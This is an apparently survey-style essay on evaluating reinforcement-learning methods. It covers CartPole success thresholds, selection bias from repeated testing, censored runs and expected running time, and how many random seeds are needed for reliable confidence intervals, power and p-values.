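Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, wanted to compare how quickly methods learn as well as their final performance, because an experimenter can often raise final performance by using more computation. They suggested counting the episodes before average performance exceeds a threshold, which they chose for each task "in an ad-hoc way". Their example is 90% of the best performance that a very heavily trained agent can achieve. That rule would give 180 for CartPole-v0 and 450 for CartPole-v1, so the actual thresholds of 195 and 475, which the paper does not derive, must have come from another rule.

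In Gymnasium, the threshold is one field in a task's entry in the registry, the list from which users load environments. Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* defines it as "The reward threshold considered for an agent to have learnt the environment". The registration code has another field for the step cap, but none for the number of test episodes or for whether the agent should keep the random part of its behaviour during the test. The 100-episode rule is therefore a convention that experimenters can follow or ignore. Users can also override the cap when loading the task, but this does not change the threshold. With a cap of 1,000 steps, 475 would be less than half of the maximum.

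The registered threshold for CartPole-v1 is 475, but the Farama Foundation's CartPole page has not always given that number. An older version gave 475. A later version, online in March 2026, gave the maximum returns instead, which are 500 for v1 and 200 for v0. Anyone who followed that version would have required a perfect score in every test episode. By November 2026, the page listed the maximum and the threshold separately.

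### What an average of 475 permits

Suppose a policy balances the pole for all 500 steps in 95% of episodes and drops it after 10 steps in the rest. Its average return is

0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 10 = 475.5,

so it has solved CartPole, although it fails almost immediately in one episode out of 20. Very different policies have nearly the same average.

| Behaviour | Episodes that last 500 steps | Average return |
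|---|---|---|
| Falls after 10 steps in 5% of episodes | 95% | 475.5 |
| Falls after 250 steps in 10% of episodes | 90% | 475 |
| Falls after 400 steps in 25% of episodes | 75% | 475 |
| Always falls after 476 steps | 0% | 476 |

The difference between these policies would matter to someone who wanted a controller for a real machine. The last policy might only need a small correction for drift, while the first can't handle some starting positions at all. Reporting both the average return and the share of episodes that reach the cap would distinguish them.

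Gymnasium offers a second reward scheme for CartPole, closer to the original research, in which every step earns 0 and a fall earns -1. The Farama Foundation lists its threshold as 0, which an agent can reach only by never falling. None of the four policies in the table would reach that threshold, even though the physics is the same.

### Passing by luck

Experimenters estimate a policy's average return from a limited number of test episodes, so a policy below the threshold can pass by luck. Take one whose true average is 470, with a standard deviation of 60 between episodes. The average of n test episodes scatters around 470 with a standard deviation of 60/√n, and the chance that it reaches 475 is approximately

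P(pass) ≈ 1 − Φ((475 − 470)/(60/√n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. With 20 episodes the averages scatter by 13.4 points, and the policy passes about 35% of the time. With 100 episodes they scatter by 6 points, and it passes about 20% of the time. Reducing the chance to 5% would take about 390 episodes.

The formula assumes that the averages follow a bell-shaped curve. Individual CartPole returns don't follow one, because they can't exceed 500 and a good policy usually scores exactly 500. A policy that scores 500 in 80% of episodes and 350 in the other 20% also has an average of 470 and a standard deviation of 60. It passes a 20-episode test if the pole falls in no more than three episodes, which happens 41% of the time. It passes a 100-episode test if the pole falls in no more than 16, which happens 19% of the time. The approximation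 is therefore good for 100 episodes and rough for 20. It would be worse for a policy with rare but very early falls, because one of them can decide a short test.

Most experimenters test the agent repeatedly during training and stop at the first pass. If the agent's true average stays at 470 and each test uses new episodes, the chance of at least one pass in k tests is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of passing a single test.

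| Number of tests | 20 episodes per test | 100 episodes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 20% |
| 5 | 89% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that levels off just below the threshold will almost certainly pass eventually if the experimenter tests it often enough. The same selection bias makes the best of many hyperparameter settings look better than it is. It also distorts comparisons between methods, since a method tested every 1,000 steps gets ten times as many chances to pass as one tested every 10,000.

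Retesting on new episodes removes most of the problem. If a 20-episode pass counts only when the agent also passes on 100 new episodes, the policy in the example gets through about 7% of the time per attempt. Retesting only after a pass also needs less simulation than running the 100-episode test at every checkpoint, which would take far more steps than training. One such test of a good CartPole agent takes 50,000 steps, half the whole training run in the RL Baselines3 Zoo settings.

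### When a run reaches the threshold

*Time to threshold* is the number of steps or seconds a run needs to first reach the threshold. The run's score can later drop below the threshold, so this number can be very different from the time the run needs to reach the threshold and stay above it. Here is an invented run on CartPole-v1, tested every 10,000 steps.

| Steps (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
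|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 120 | 310 | 478 | 350 | 460 | 482 | 490 | 495 |

The run first crosses 475 at 30,000 steps but stays above it only from 60,000. For someone who saves the agent at the first pass, 30,000 may be enough, provided that the score of 478 was not luck, but someone who needs stable training would use 60,000. Fan and colleagues used a rule of the second kind for one of their three criteria when comparing SAPO and PPO. Whether a run "stays above" 475 depends on when training ends, because a longer run has more chances to dip, so it is clearer to require a fixed number of passes in a row.

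Testing less often delays the measured crossing. With a test every 20,000 steps, the experimenter would have missed the 478 and recorded a first crossing at 60,000 steps. Wide spacing also hides differences between fast methods. If one method needs 4,000 steps and another 9,000, but the first test comes at 10,000, the experimenter will record 10,000 steps for both.

The 100-consecutive-episode rule causes a longer delay if an experimenter applies it to the training episodes. If an agent goes from 20 steps per episode to a perfect 500 in a single update, the average of its last 100 episodes still includes the early failures. It passes 475 only after 95 perfect episodes, or 47,500 steps. A separate test would have shown the improvement immediately. On v0, a jump from 20 steps to a perfect 200 would take 98 perfect episodes to show, but only 19,600 steps. For a fast learner on CartPole-v1, this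 delay could make up most of the reported training time, and a method that learned twice as fast would then look only slightly better.

Some papers measure the time to solve the task on an averaged curve instead of on each run. *HAEPO* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with a new method, also called HAEPO, that gives each training episode a single weight. Over five seeds on CartPole-v1, PPO's average curve reached the maximum return after about 40 seconds and HAEPO's after about 130 seconds. The paper calls this solving the task but states no numerical threshold. An average over five runs can equal 500 only when all five are perfect, so these times are close to those of the slowest run for each method. Even at a threshold of 475, a single run at 374 would keep the average below the threshold if the other four were at 500. The average curve can therefore cross the threshold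 much later than the average of the individual crossing times.

Time to threshold also needs a clear unit. In *Solving the scalarization issues of Advantage-based Reinforcement Learning algorithms*, Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021) compared A2C with a modified version on three tasks, with ten runs each. On CartPole, with a threshold of 195 and no stated number of test episodes, they report that A2C needed 999 steps and their version 848, a 1.18-fold speedup. These are evidently training steps, each of which uses a batch of several environment steps, because 848 environment steps would hold only about four successful 200-step episodes. Both methods used batches of 64 on CartPole, so the speedup is the same in environment steps. On a version of Mountain Car, however, A2C used batches of 16 and the new version batches of 64. A2C needed 2,702 training steps and the new version 2,511, a reported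 1.08-fold speedup. Multiplied by the batch sizes, these come to about 43,000 and 161,000 environment steps, so the new version needed almost four times as many.

### Runs that never arrive

A run that has not reached the threshold when its budget ends is a *censored run*. We know only that its time to threshold exceeds the budget. Leaving such runs out makes an unreliable method look fast, because the average then includes only its successful runs. The Gym website once calculated its results this way, according to *Fast Reinforcement Learning with Incremental Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020), which compares methods by the number of episodes they needed to reach Gym's thresholds.

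In the tutorial *simple algoritms for solving cartpole*, hill climbing starts from random weights for a very simple policy, adds small random changes and keeps those that increase the reward. Successful trials needed 7.43 episodes on average, fewer than random search, which tries unrelated sets of weights. But more than half of the hill-climbing trials got stuck at a starting point where no small change helped, so the 7.43 average describes the method's speed only when the starting point is already known to be good.

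The *expected running time* includes the failures:

expected running time = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs.

It estimates the total cost for a user who starts a run, gives up when the budget ends, and tries again with a new seed until one run succeeds. If a share p of runs succeeds, there will be (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success. With an average successful time of T and a budget of B, the formula becomes

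expected running time = T + B × (1 − p)/p.

If exactly half of the hill-climbing trials got stuck and the user abandoned each one after 100 episodes, the expected running time would be 7.43 + 100, or about 107 episodes. Since more than half got stuck, the actual expected time with that cutoff would be higher.

In the following invented comparison, each method has ten runs and a budget of 200,000 steps per run.

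| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average of successful runs only | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Average of all runs, with failures counted as 200,000 | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected running time | 240,000 | 90,000 |

Method A is more than twice as fast if we leave out the failed runs, but less than half as fast if we count them. The third row shows a common compromise, but it treats a failed run as if it had succeeded at the last moment.

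Expected running time depends on the budget, so an author has to report both. If all of A's successes came within 60,000 steps, a user who stopped every run there would reduce A's expected running time to 100,000 steps. The measure also assumes that a failed run can be repeated, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a team that can train only once on a physical robot would want to know the success rate first.

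Readers can estimate a method's expected running time, which includes the steps spent on failed runs, if a paper reports the success rate, the average length of the successful runs and the step budget. Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, report all three for SCORER, which splits a DQN-style network into two parts that learn at different speeds. They compared it with R2D2, a relative of DQN with a memory, on small grid-world tasks, using 30 seeds and a budget of a million steps per run. On a task with moving obstacles, SCORER succeeded in 83% of runs and R2D2 in 73%, and their successful runs took 0.5 and 0.7 million steps on average. The expected running times are about 0.70 and 1.06 million steps, so counting the failures slightly increases SCORER's advantage, from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.5. On the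 Four Rooms task, SCORER succeeded in 97% of runs and R2D2 in none. R2D2's estimated running time there is infinite, since its runs used 30 million steps in total without a success. If the paper had reported only the average of successful runs, R2D2 would have had no entry for this task, and a reader could have mistaken the gap for missing data.

Another option is to plot the share of runs that have reached the threshold against the number of steps. Martinez and colleagues show this curve for Deep Sea, a task designed to be hard to explore. In the random version of the task, nearly all SCORER runs eventually solved it, while the baseline levelled off at around 20%. The curve shows both speed and reliability, and censored runs need no special treatment because they never add to the curve.

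### Other ways to set a threshold

Many tasks have no official threshold, so authors must choose one. For their grid-world tasks, Martinez and colleagues set the threshold at 99% of the best score achieved by any run of any method. This rule adapts to different reward scales and requires no prior knowledge of what a good score is, but it makes one method's result depend on which other methods are in the comparison. If a single lucky run scores 600 and all the others level off at 580, the threshold is 594 and every other run fails. The best score on each grid-world task was 1.00, so the rule amounted to a fixed threshold of 0.99 and caused no problem. On CartPole-v1, a single run with the maximum score of 500 would set the threshold at 495.

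*One-shot World Models Using a Transformer Trained on a Synthetic Prior* (2024) uses the distance between expert and random play:

threshold = R_max − 0.03 × (R_max − R_random).

The factor of 0.03 comes from CartPole-v0. A random policy there lasts about 20 steps, so the rule gives 200 − 0.03 × 180 ≈ 195. On v1 it would give about 486, so the official 475 is again more lenient. The rule works on tasks where all returns are negative, unlike a percentage of the maximum.

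Pendulum is such a task, and Gymnasium registers no threshold for it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) derives a threshold of −200 from the reward formula by allowing an average loss of one point per step over 200 steps. In the tuning experiment described earlier, Raffin put the best achievable average at about −200, so this threshold may leave much less room for error than the derivation suggests. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the same paper requires 1,500 points, because 1,000 steps upright earn 1,000 points and steady forward movement should add at least 0.5 per step. The paper treats a score of 1,500 as a sign of stable walking, but a policy that sprints, earns four points per step and falls after 400 steps would score 1,600. The paper does advise caution, because rewards for speed have no upper limit.

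*An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes its thresholds for one group of robot tasks from earlier papers, because agents rarely reach the theoretical maximum of 1,000. For tasks built for the study, it uses returns that gave satisfactory outcomes. The new method's results can't influence a threshold taken from earlier work. Researchers who set a threshold after seeing their own learning curves can place it, even unintentionally, where their method has the largest lead.

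The size of that lead can vary a lot along the curve. Martinez and colleagues also measured the time to three fixed thresholds on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. These are the results for Double DQN, a variant of DQN, in millions of steps:

| Threshold | Double DQN | Double DQN with SCORER | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42.4 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 43.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 62.3 | 12.7 | 4.9 |

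SCORER is much faster at every threshold, but an author who reported only one could have claimed a tenfold or a fivefold speedup from the same runs. The averages include only seeds that reached the threshold, so part of the decline in speedup at higher thresholds may come from slow baseline runs dropping out. Reporting several thresholds, as Martinez and colleagues do, shows how much the speedup depends on the threshold.

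### What success on CartPole shows

CartPole is easy because the agent gets a reward at every step, a bad push has visible consequences almost at once, and there are only four inputs and two actions. The hill climber in the tutorial often found a good policy within ten episodes, long before PPO at its default settings makes its first update, and without calculating gradients. Reaching 475 therefore doesn't show that a new method can explore, plan far ahead or learn from images.

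Towers and colleagues recommend CartPole and similar tasks as "quick and simple evaluations for new algorithm implementations". A method that can't balance the pole after reasonable tuning probably has a fault. Success suggests, less strongly, that the code has no serious bug. Towers and colleagues make an exception for Mountain Car, a task in the same group on which methods that don't explore deliberately often fail. Because CartPole takes little compute, it is also useful for studying the experiments themselves, as Patterson and colleagues did with their simulated papers.

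Final returns on CartPole are little help in choosing between two good methods, since both will reach 500. Researchers therefore tend to compare speed, but CartPole takes so little learning that speed depends heavily on details such as PPO's batch size, which may not matter in a long training run. Galatolo and colleagues' modified A2C had a speedup of 1.18 on CartPole and 3.06 on Lunar Lander, with batches of 64 for both methods on both tasks. A reader would not have predicted the Lunar Lander speedup from the CartPole result alone. Galatolo and colleagues suggest that the advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, which is possible, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

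## What can three to five seeds establish about one task?

Many papers still use three to five runs per task, as the original PPO and SAC papers did, because every additional run takes as much compute as the first. In Li and colleagues' search for better learning programs, training one SAC variant for a million steps with three seeds took about 5.8 GPU-hours. At that rate, 20 seeds would take about 39 GPU-hours for one method on one task. Whether three to five runs are enough depends on how large the difference between methods is relative to the spread between runs, and on how often runs fail completely.

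### How wide the interval is

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average over n runs is

M ± t × s/√n,

where M is the average, s the standard deviation between the runs, and t a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. An interval calculated this way contains the method's true average in 95% of experiments, provided that single runs scatter in a roughly bell-shaped (normal) curve. The multiplier is close to 1.96 for large samples, but Patterson and colleagues give 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three. It grows because s is itself an estimate, and three numbers are a poor basis for it.

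| Runs | Calculation | Half-width in standard deviations | Interval if M = 300 and s = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303/√3 | 2.48 | 151 to 449 |
| 5 | 2.776/√5 | 1.24 | 226 to 374 |
| 10 | 2.262/√10 | 0.72 | 257 to 343 |
| 20 | 2.093/√20 | 0.47 | 272 to 328 |

Two more runs halve the interval at three runs. Halving it again takes about 13 runs in total.

These widths assume that s is the same in every experiment, but it varies a lot in small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, s is less than half the true standard deviation in 22% of experiments with three runs and 9% of those with five. The multiplier accounts for this variation on average over many experiments, but the reader of a single paper still can't tell whether a narrow interval comes from a consistent method or from three runs that happened to agree.

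*CRAX* measured how quickly intervals narrow in practice by training eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps. Averaged over tasks, methods, and both reward and harm, the half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the average score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. The paper describes the gain from further seeds as small on most tasks, although it uses ten for its main comparison. By the formula above, going from five seeds to 20 should still cut the interval by about 60%, from ±22% to about ±8%, which would make it much easier to separate two methods whose averages differ by 15%.

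The tasks differed widely. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, two navigation tasks, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. (The paper's main text gives 30% for the hardest tasks with 20 seeds and its appendix gives the same figure with ten, so it is unclear how much the last ten seeds helped there.)

On Point Push and on Reacher Reach, a task with a two-jointed arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, and the next 17 varied more. If scores were normally distributed, a method's three-run t-interval would be narrower than its 20-run interval only about 3.5% of the time, and averaging over eight methods, as the CRAX figures do, should make this even rarer. More likely, the scores are not normally distributed. The CRAX team notes that agents occasionally fail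 to learn a useful policy on the hardest tasks, and three runs can easily include no such failure.

### How large a difference must be

The *power* of an experiment is the probability that its statistical test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, using a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when the methods are equal.

Suppose that single runs of both methods scatter with standard deviation σ and that their true averages differ by Δ. With n runs each, the measured difference scatters around Δ with standard deviation σ√(2/n). The test counts it as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, Δ has to lie a further 0.84 times that amount above the bar, so

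Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. For small samples, the formula underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the same few runs, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.776 with three runs per method and to 2.306 with five.

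| Runs per method | Smallest detectable difference by the formula | With a t-test | Chance of detecting a difference of 1σ with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.80 × √(2/3) = 2.29σ | 3.1σ | 16% |
| 5 | 2.80 × √(2/5) = 1.77σ | 2.0σ | 29% |
| 10 | 2.80 × √(2/10) = 1.25σ | 1.3σ | 56% |
| 20 | 2.80 × √(2/20) = 0.89σ | 0.9σ | 87% |

If single runs scatter by 60 points, three runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about 184 points, and five can detect about 121. A result of "no significant difference" from three runs is therefore very weak evidence against a smaller difference.

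Low power also makes significant differences look larger than they are. With three runs per method, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 2.776 × √(2/3) = 2.27 times the estimated standard deviation. If the true difference is one standard deviation, it will therefore appear more than twice as large, relative to the estimated standard deviation, in the few experiments that detect it.

Planning the number of runs requires an estimate of σ, and a small pilot experiment can easily give one that is much too low. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference of 30 points and estimates σ as 30 when it is really 60. The formula then gives 16 runs per method instead of 63, and the power drops from 80% to about 28%.

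Researchers brought these calculations into deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and 2018. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* used a version that needs no formula. It raises the scores of existing runs by a fixed proportion, such as 25%, then resamples the original and raised scores many times and counts how often a test detects the difference. The existing TRPO runs on Hopper were enough, but less stable combinations of method and task needed more runs. The paper does not recommend a specific number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas et al., 2018) is about power analysis for such experiments.

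*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared ACKTR, a policy-gradient method, with DDPG on Walker2d, using five runs of each. ACKTR beat DDPG by 44%, but the 95% interval for that advantage ran from −81% to +112%.

Some recent gains are equally hard to separate from chance. When Li and colleagues started their search from strong public implementations of SAC, average returns rose on all nine tasks. Each average came from three runs, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the combined spread of the old and new runs. The clearest gain, on a task where a simulated walker has to run, was 2.2 times that spread. This gives t = 3.1, just above the threshold of 2.776, and the other eight gains would fall below it. The search may still have helped on most of the tasks. If it had no effect, all nine differences would have the same sign only 0.4% of the time, although choosing the best of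 many candidate programs could have biased the results upwards. A few runs on each of many tasks can therefore support a claim about the average effect without supporting one about any single task.

### The lowest possible p-value

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the methods were equal. A t-test calculates it by assuming the scores follow a bell curve. An *exact* test avoids that assumption by counting the possible arrangements of the data, which are few when there are few runs.

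Running methods A and B once on each of five seeds gives five matched pairs. If the methods are equal, each pair is as likely to favour A as B, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns. All five pairs favour the same method in two of these patterns, one for each method. This is the most extreme result, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/32 = 0.0625.

Without matching, the test counts the ways to divide the scores into two groups. Six scores can be divided into three for A and three for B in 20 ways. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

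| Runs per method | Lowest two-sided p-value, matched pairs | Lowest two-sided p-value, unmatched runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 | 2/16 = 0.125 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 | 2/32 = 0.0625 | 2/252 = 0.0079 |
| 7 | 2/128 = 0.0156 | 2/3,432 = 0.0006 |
| 10 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 | 2/184,756 = 0.00001 |

With three runs per method, no exact two-sided test can reach the conventional significance level of 0.05. A t-test can, but only because it assumes that results are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that.

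Matching raises the minimum, so it is worth doing only if the paired runs have something in common, such as the same sequence of mazes. A shared seed number alone probably helps little, because two methods use their random numbers differently and soon collect different data. The experimenter should choose between the two tests before seeing the scores.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) shows how the minimum p-value affects published results. The paper compares a new method for agents that learn a series of tasks with 14 alternatives over seven matched seeds. For each alternative on a set of navigation tasks, it tests one measure of learning performance and one of how much earlier tasks helped. Of these 28 comparisons, 27 have a p-value of exactly 0.016, the lowest that seven pairs allow. This value means that all seven pairs favoured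 the new method, but it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. On the performance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the confidence interval for the advantage was 0.09 to 0.27 over one alternative and 0.46 to 0.59 over another, though both comparisons have the same p-value.

The minimum p-value also limits how well authors can correct for multiple comparisons. Running many tests will produce some differences by chance, and the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For four tests the threshold is 0.0125, which seven matched pairs can never reach. For 28 tests it is 0.0018, which requires at least 11 pairs. Nath and colleagues state that they made no such correction. Their confidence intervals suggest that most of the differences are real, but after a correction none could have been statistically significant, however large.

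### Ten identical runs in two groups

The same counting helps to interpret a result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that made many researchers distrust small numbers of seeds. The paper took ten runs of TRPO on Half-Cheetah that differed only in their random seed and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were far apart for much of training, and a reader who saw them under different names would have concluded that one method was better. The paper reports t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups.

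These two figures are averages of tests made along the whole training curve, not results of a single comparison of final scores. Points on a learning curve are far from independent, because a run that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. An exact test of five runs against five could not have given a p-value below 0.0079, so the reported p-value is so small partly because of the t-test's assumptions.

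The experiment shows that two averages, each over five runs of the same agent, can look like results from two different methods. It reports only one split of one set of runs, so it can't show how often this happens. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and most would have given curves closer together. If the test's assumptions held, a random split would produce a p-value this low about once in 600 attempts, so either the split was very unlucky or those assumptions failed.

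### Scores from 100 runs per task

Checking whether scores follow a bell curve takes far more runs than most papers have. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Each PPO run lasted ten million environment steps and each SAC run one million, with a single copy of the environment. A run's score was its average return over all of training.

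A standard test found a significant departure from a normal curve in about 68% of the resulting distributions. Some of these had one peak and a long tail, and others had two separate peaks because some runs learned the task and the rest did not.

The two-peaked shape was particularly clear for PPO on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing up a hanging pole. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near zero. The average lay between the two groups, where few individual runs were. Even the range of one standard deviation around the average did not reach the failed runs. (How to summarise such results is the subject of the next section.)

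Tanaka and Mahmood also measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a percentage of the possible score range. On 21 tasks that all the compared methods could learn to some extent, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. They excluded tasks on which nearly all of some method's runs failed, because a method that always fails has a very small gap. In their supervised-learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%.

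Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC at one default configuration each, so tuning might make the failures on pendulum-swingup rarer. But many papers also use default configurations for their baselines, and their three to five runs may be too few to reveal the failures.

### How often a few runs miss a failure

If a share f of all runs fails, the chance that n runs include no failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. For PPO on pendulum-swingup, where f = 0.3, the chance that every run succeeds would be 0.7³ = 34% with three runs and 0.7⁵ = 17% with five. About one in three experiments with three seeds would therefore make PPO look fully reliable on this task.

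| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Read in the other direction, the formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect record. The limit is the value of f at which that record would have had only a 5% chance:

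(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a method succeeds in all five runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%. A method that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five runs in about one experiment out of 20. The limit is 63% after three successes in three runs, 26% after ten in ten and 14% after 20 in 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a method fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 runs without a failure.

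Missed failures also make the confidence interval unreliable. Suppose that successful runs on pendulum-swingup all score 1 and failed runs all score 0, with a true average of 0.7. If all three runs succeed, s is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains 0.7 in only 63% of experiments with three runs, compared with 83% with five and 96% with ten. Real scores vary a little among successful runs and among failed runs, but this changes the result only slightly if the two groups are far apart.

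Detecting rarer failures takes more runs. On Puddle World, a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs scored very low. One sample of ten runs contained no failures, and four kinds of confidence interval calculated from it lay entirely above the true average. A fifth kind, which assumes very little about the scores, contained the true average but was so wide that separating DQN from another method took as many as 1,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals in this example and 30 for an accurate average. Even so, by the table above, 36% of samples of 20 would contain no failed run.

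When some runs fail, two identical methods can easily seem different. Suppose an experimenter trains PPO on pendulum-swingup under two names. With three runs under each name, the numbers of failures will differ by at least two 17% of the time. With five runs each, they will differ by at least two 30% of the time, which will make one name's success rate seem at least 40 percentage points higher than the other's.

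### Mountain Car with three and ten seeds

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated an evolved version of DQN on Mountain Car, where the agent has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. The agent loses a point per step, and the episode ends after 200 steps, so a return of −200 means it never got out. The evolved program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. The original DQN scored −200 on all ten.

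The ten individual returns explain the gap. Eight runs learned to escape and scored between −154 and −121, with an average of about −131. The other two stayed at −200. An average over three seeds then depends mostly on how many failures it includes:

| Failures among three seeds | Approximate average return | Share of all possible sets of three from these ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −131 | 47% |
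| 1 | −154 | 47% |
| 2 | −177 | 7% |

In the earlier experiment, two of the three seeds failed. If the true failure rate is 20%, about 10% of three-seed experiments will have at least two failures. The worst successful run scored about −154, and no run scored between that and −200.

Ten seeds are enough to show that the evolved program is better, because a split as uneven as eight successes against none would have a probability of about 0.0007 if the two programs were equally likely to succeed. The program's reliability is still uncertain, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%.

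Li and colleagues added seeds for both programs after noticing that the average was unstable, which is better than keeping the unstable figure. But if an author adds runs only after a disappointing result, the comparison favors the new method, because its lucky results are never rechecked. A fixed rule, such as ten seeds for every task where some runs succeed and others fail, would avoid this.

Other tasks in the same paper also had mixed outcomes but stayed at three seeds. In one, a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. The original SAC program scored 26, 5 and 3,425, and the evolved one scored 4,607, 3 and 4,617. The average rose by 167%, but the evolved program succeeded in only one more run than the original. If two identical programs each succeeded half the time, the second would have more successes than the first in 34% of three-seed experiments.

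### What a few runs are enough for

Three runs can establish a difference that is very large compared with the spread between runs. On Half-Cheetah, CleanRL's SAC averaged about 11,000 and Li and colleagues' own starting version about 5,100. That gap is more than 35 times its standard error, the typical random error in a difference between two such averages. An exact test would still give p = 0.10, but equal programs could produce this result only through an extraordinary pattern of hidden failures.

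Tanaka and Mahmood found a similarly clear difference between DQN and Rainbow when they trained each 100 times on five Atari games. Averaged over the games, a 5th-percentile Rainbow run scored 49% of the possible range, while a 95th-percentile DQN run scored 28%. If a game's two distributions are that far apart, all three Rainbow runs in a three-seed comparison will beat all three DQN runs at least 73% of the time (0.95⁶). An experiment this small would usually rank the two methods correctly, but it would measure the size of the advantage poorly.

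One successful run is enough to prove that a method can learn a task. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and moves it, Li and colleagues' evolved program scored 3, 2,887 and 4 in three runs, while the original program never scored above 10. Li and colleagues describe such a result as "a solution that sometimes trains", which is more informative than the 141-fold increase in the average. Three runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the evolved program trains, since one success in three is compatible with a success rate from about 1% to 91%. They also don't prove that the original program can't learn the task, because its success rate could still be as high as 63% after three failures.

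A few runs can also reveal frequent failures. If all three runs of a method fail, its true failure rate is probably at least 37%, because at any lower rate three failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance. With five runs, this lower bound is 55% if all five fail, about 8% if two fail and about 1% if one fails. One failed run may therefore be a rare accident or the only sign of a common problem, and an author who finds one should train more agents before treating it as an outlier.

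## Which statistics should be reported when runs are few?

Suppose an experimenter trains an agent five times on a task where returns lie between 0 and 500. The final returns are 20, 420, 460, 470 and 480. A random policy also scores about 20, so the agent learned nothing in one run and learned the task well in the other four. The experimenter could correctly report a mean of 370 or a median of 460, and an error bar of 88 (the standard error of the mean) or 197 (the standard deviation).

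### Six summaries of the same runs

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,850/5 | 370 | What do runs return on average? |
| Median | The third of the five sorted scores | 460 | What return do half the runs reach? |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | (420 + 460 + 470)/3 | 450 | What does the middle half of the runs average? |
| Standard deviation | √(155,200/4) | 197 | How widely do single runs scatter? |
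| Standard error | 197/√5 | 88 | How far is a five-run mean typically from the true mean? |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | Resampling, explained below | 192 to 472 | Which true means fit these runs? |

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. With five runs, a quarter is 1.25 runs, so the IQM drops one run at each end.

The mean is useful to someone who will train many agents and cares about their total return, but no run scored within 49 points of it. The median describes a typical run but doesn't show how badly the failed run did. It would be 460 whether that run scored 0 or 459.

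The two error bars differ because the standard deviation describes how much runs vary, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty about their mean (*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, 2026). Both bars extend beyond the possible scores, which they should not do. The mean plus or minus one standard deviation runs from 173 to 567, and the t-interval from the previous section runs from 125 to 615. A conference checklist reproduced in *SEAR* (2026) warns against such symmetric bars when the scores are skewed.

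A bootstrap interval avoids impossible values because it uses only scores that occurred. The computer draws five scores from the original five, with repeats allowed, and records their mean. One draw might be 20, 20, 460, 480 and 480, with a mean of 292. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recorded means form the interval. The interval is wide because about a third of the draws omit the failed run (0.8⁵ = 33%), while 6% include it at least three times.

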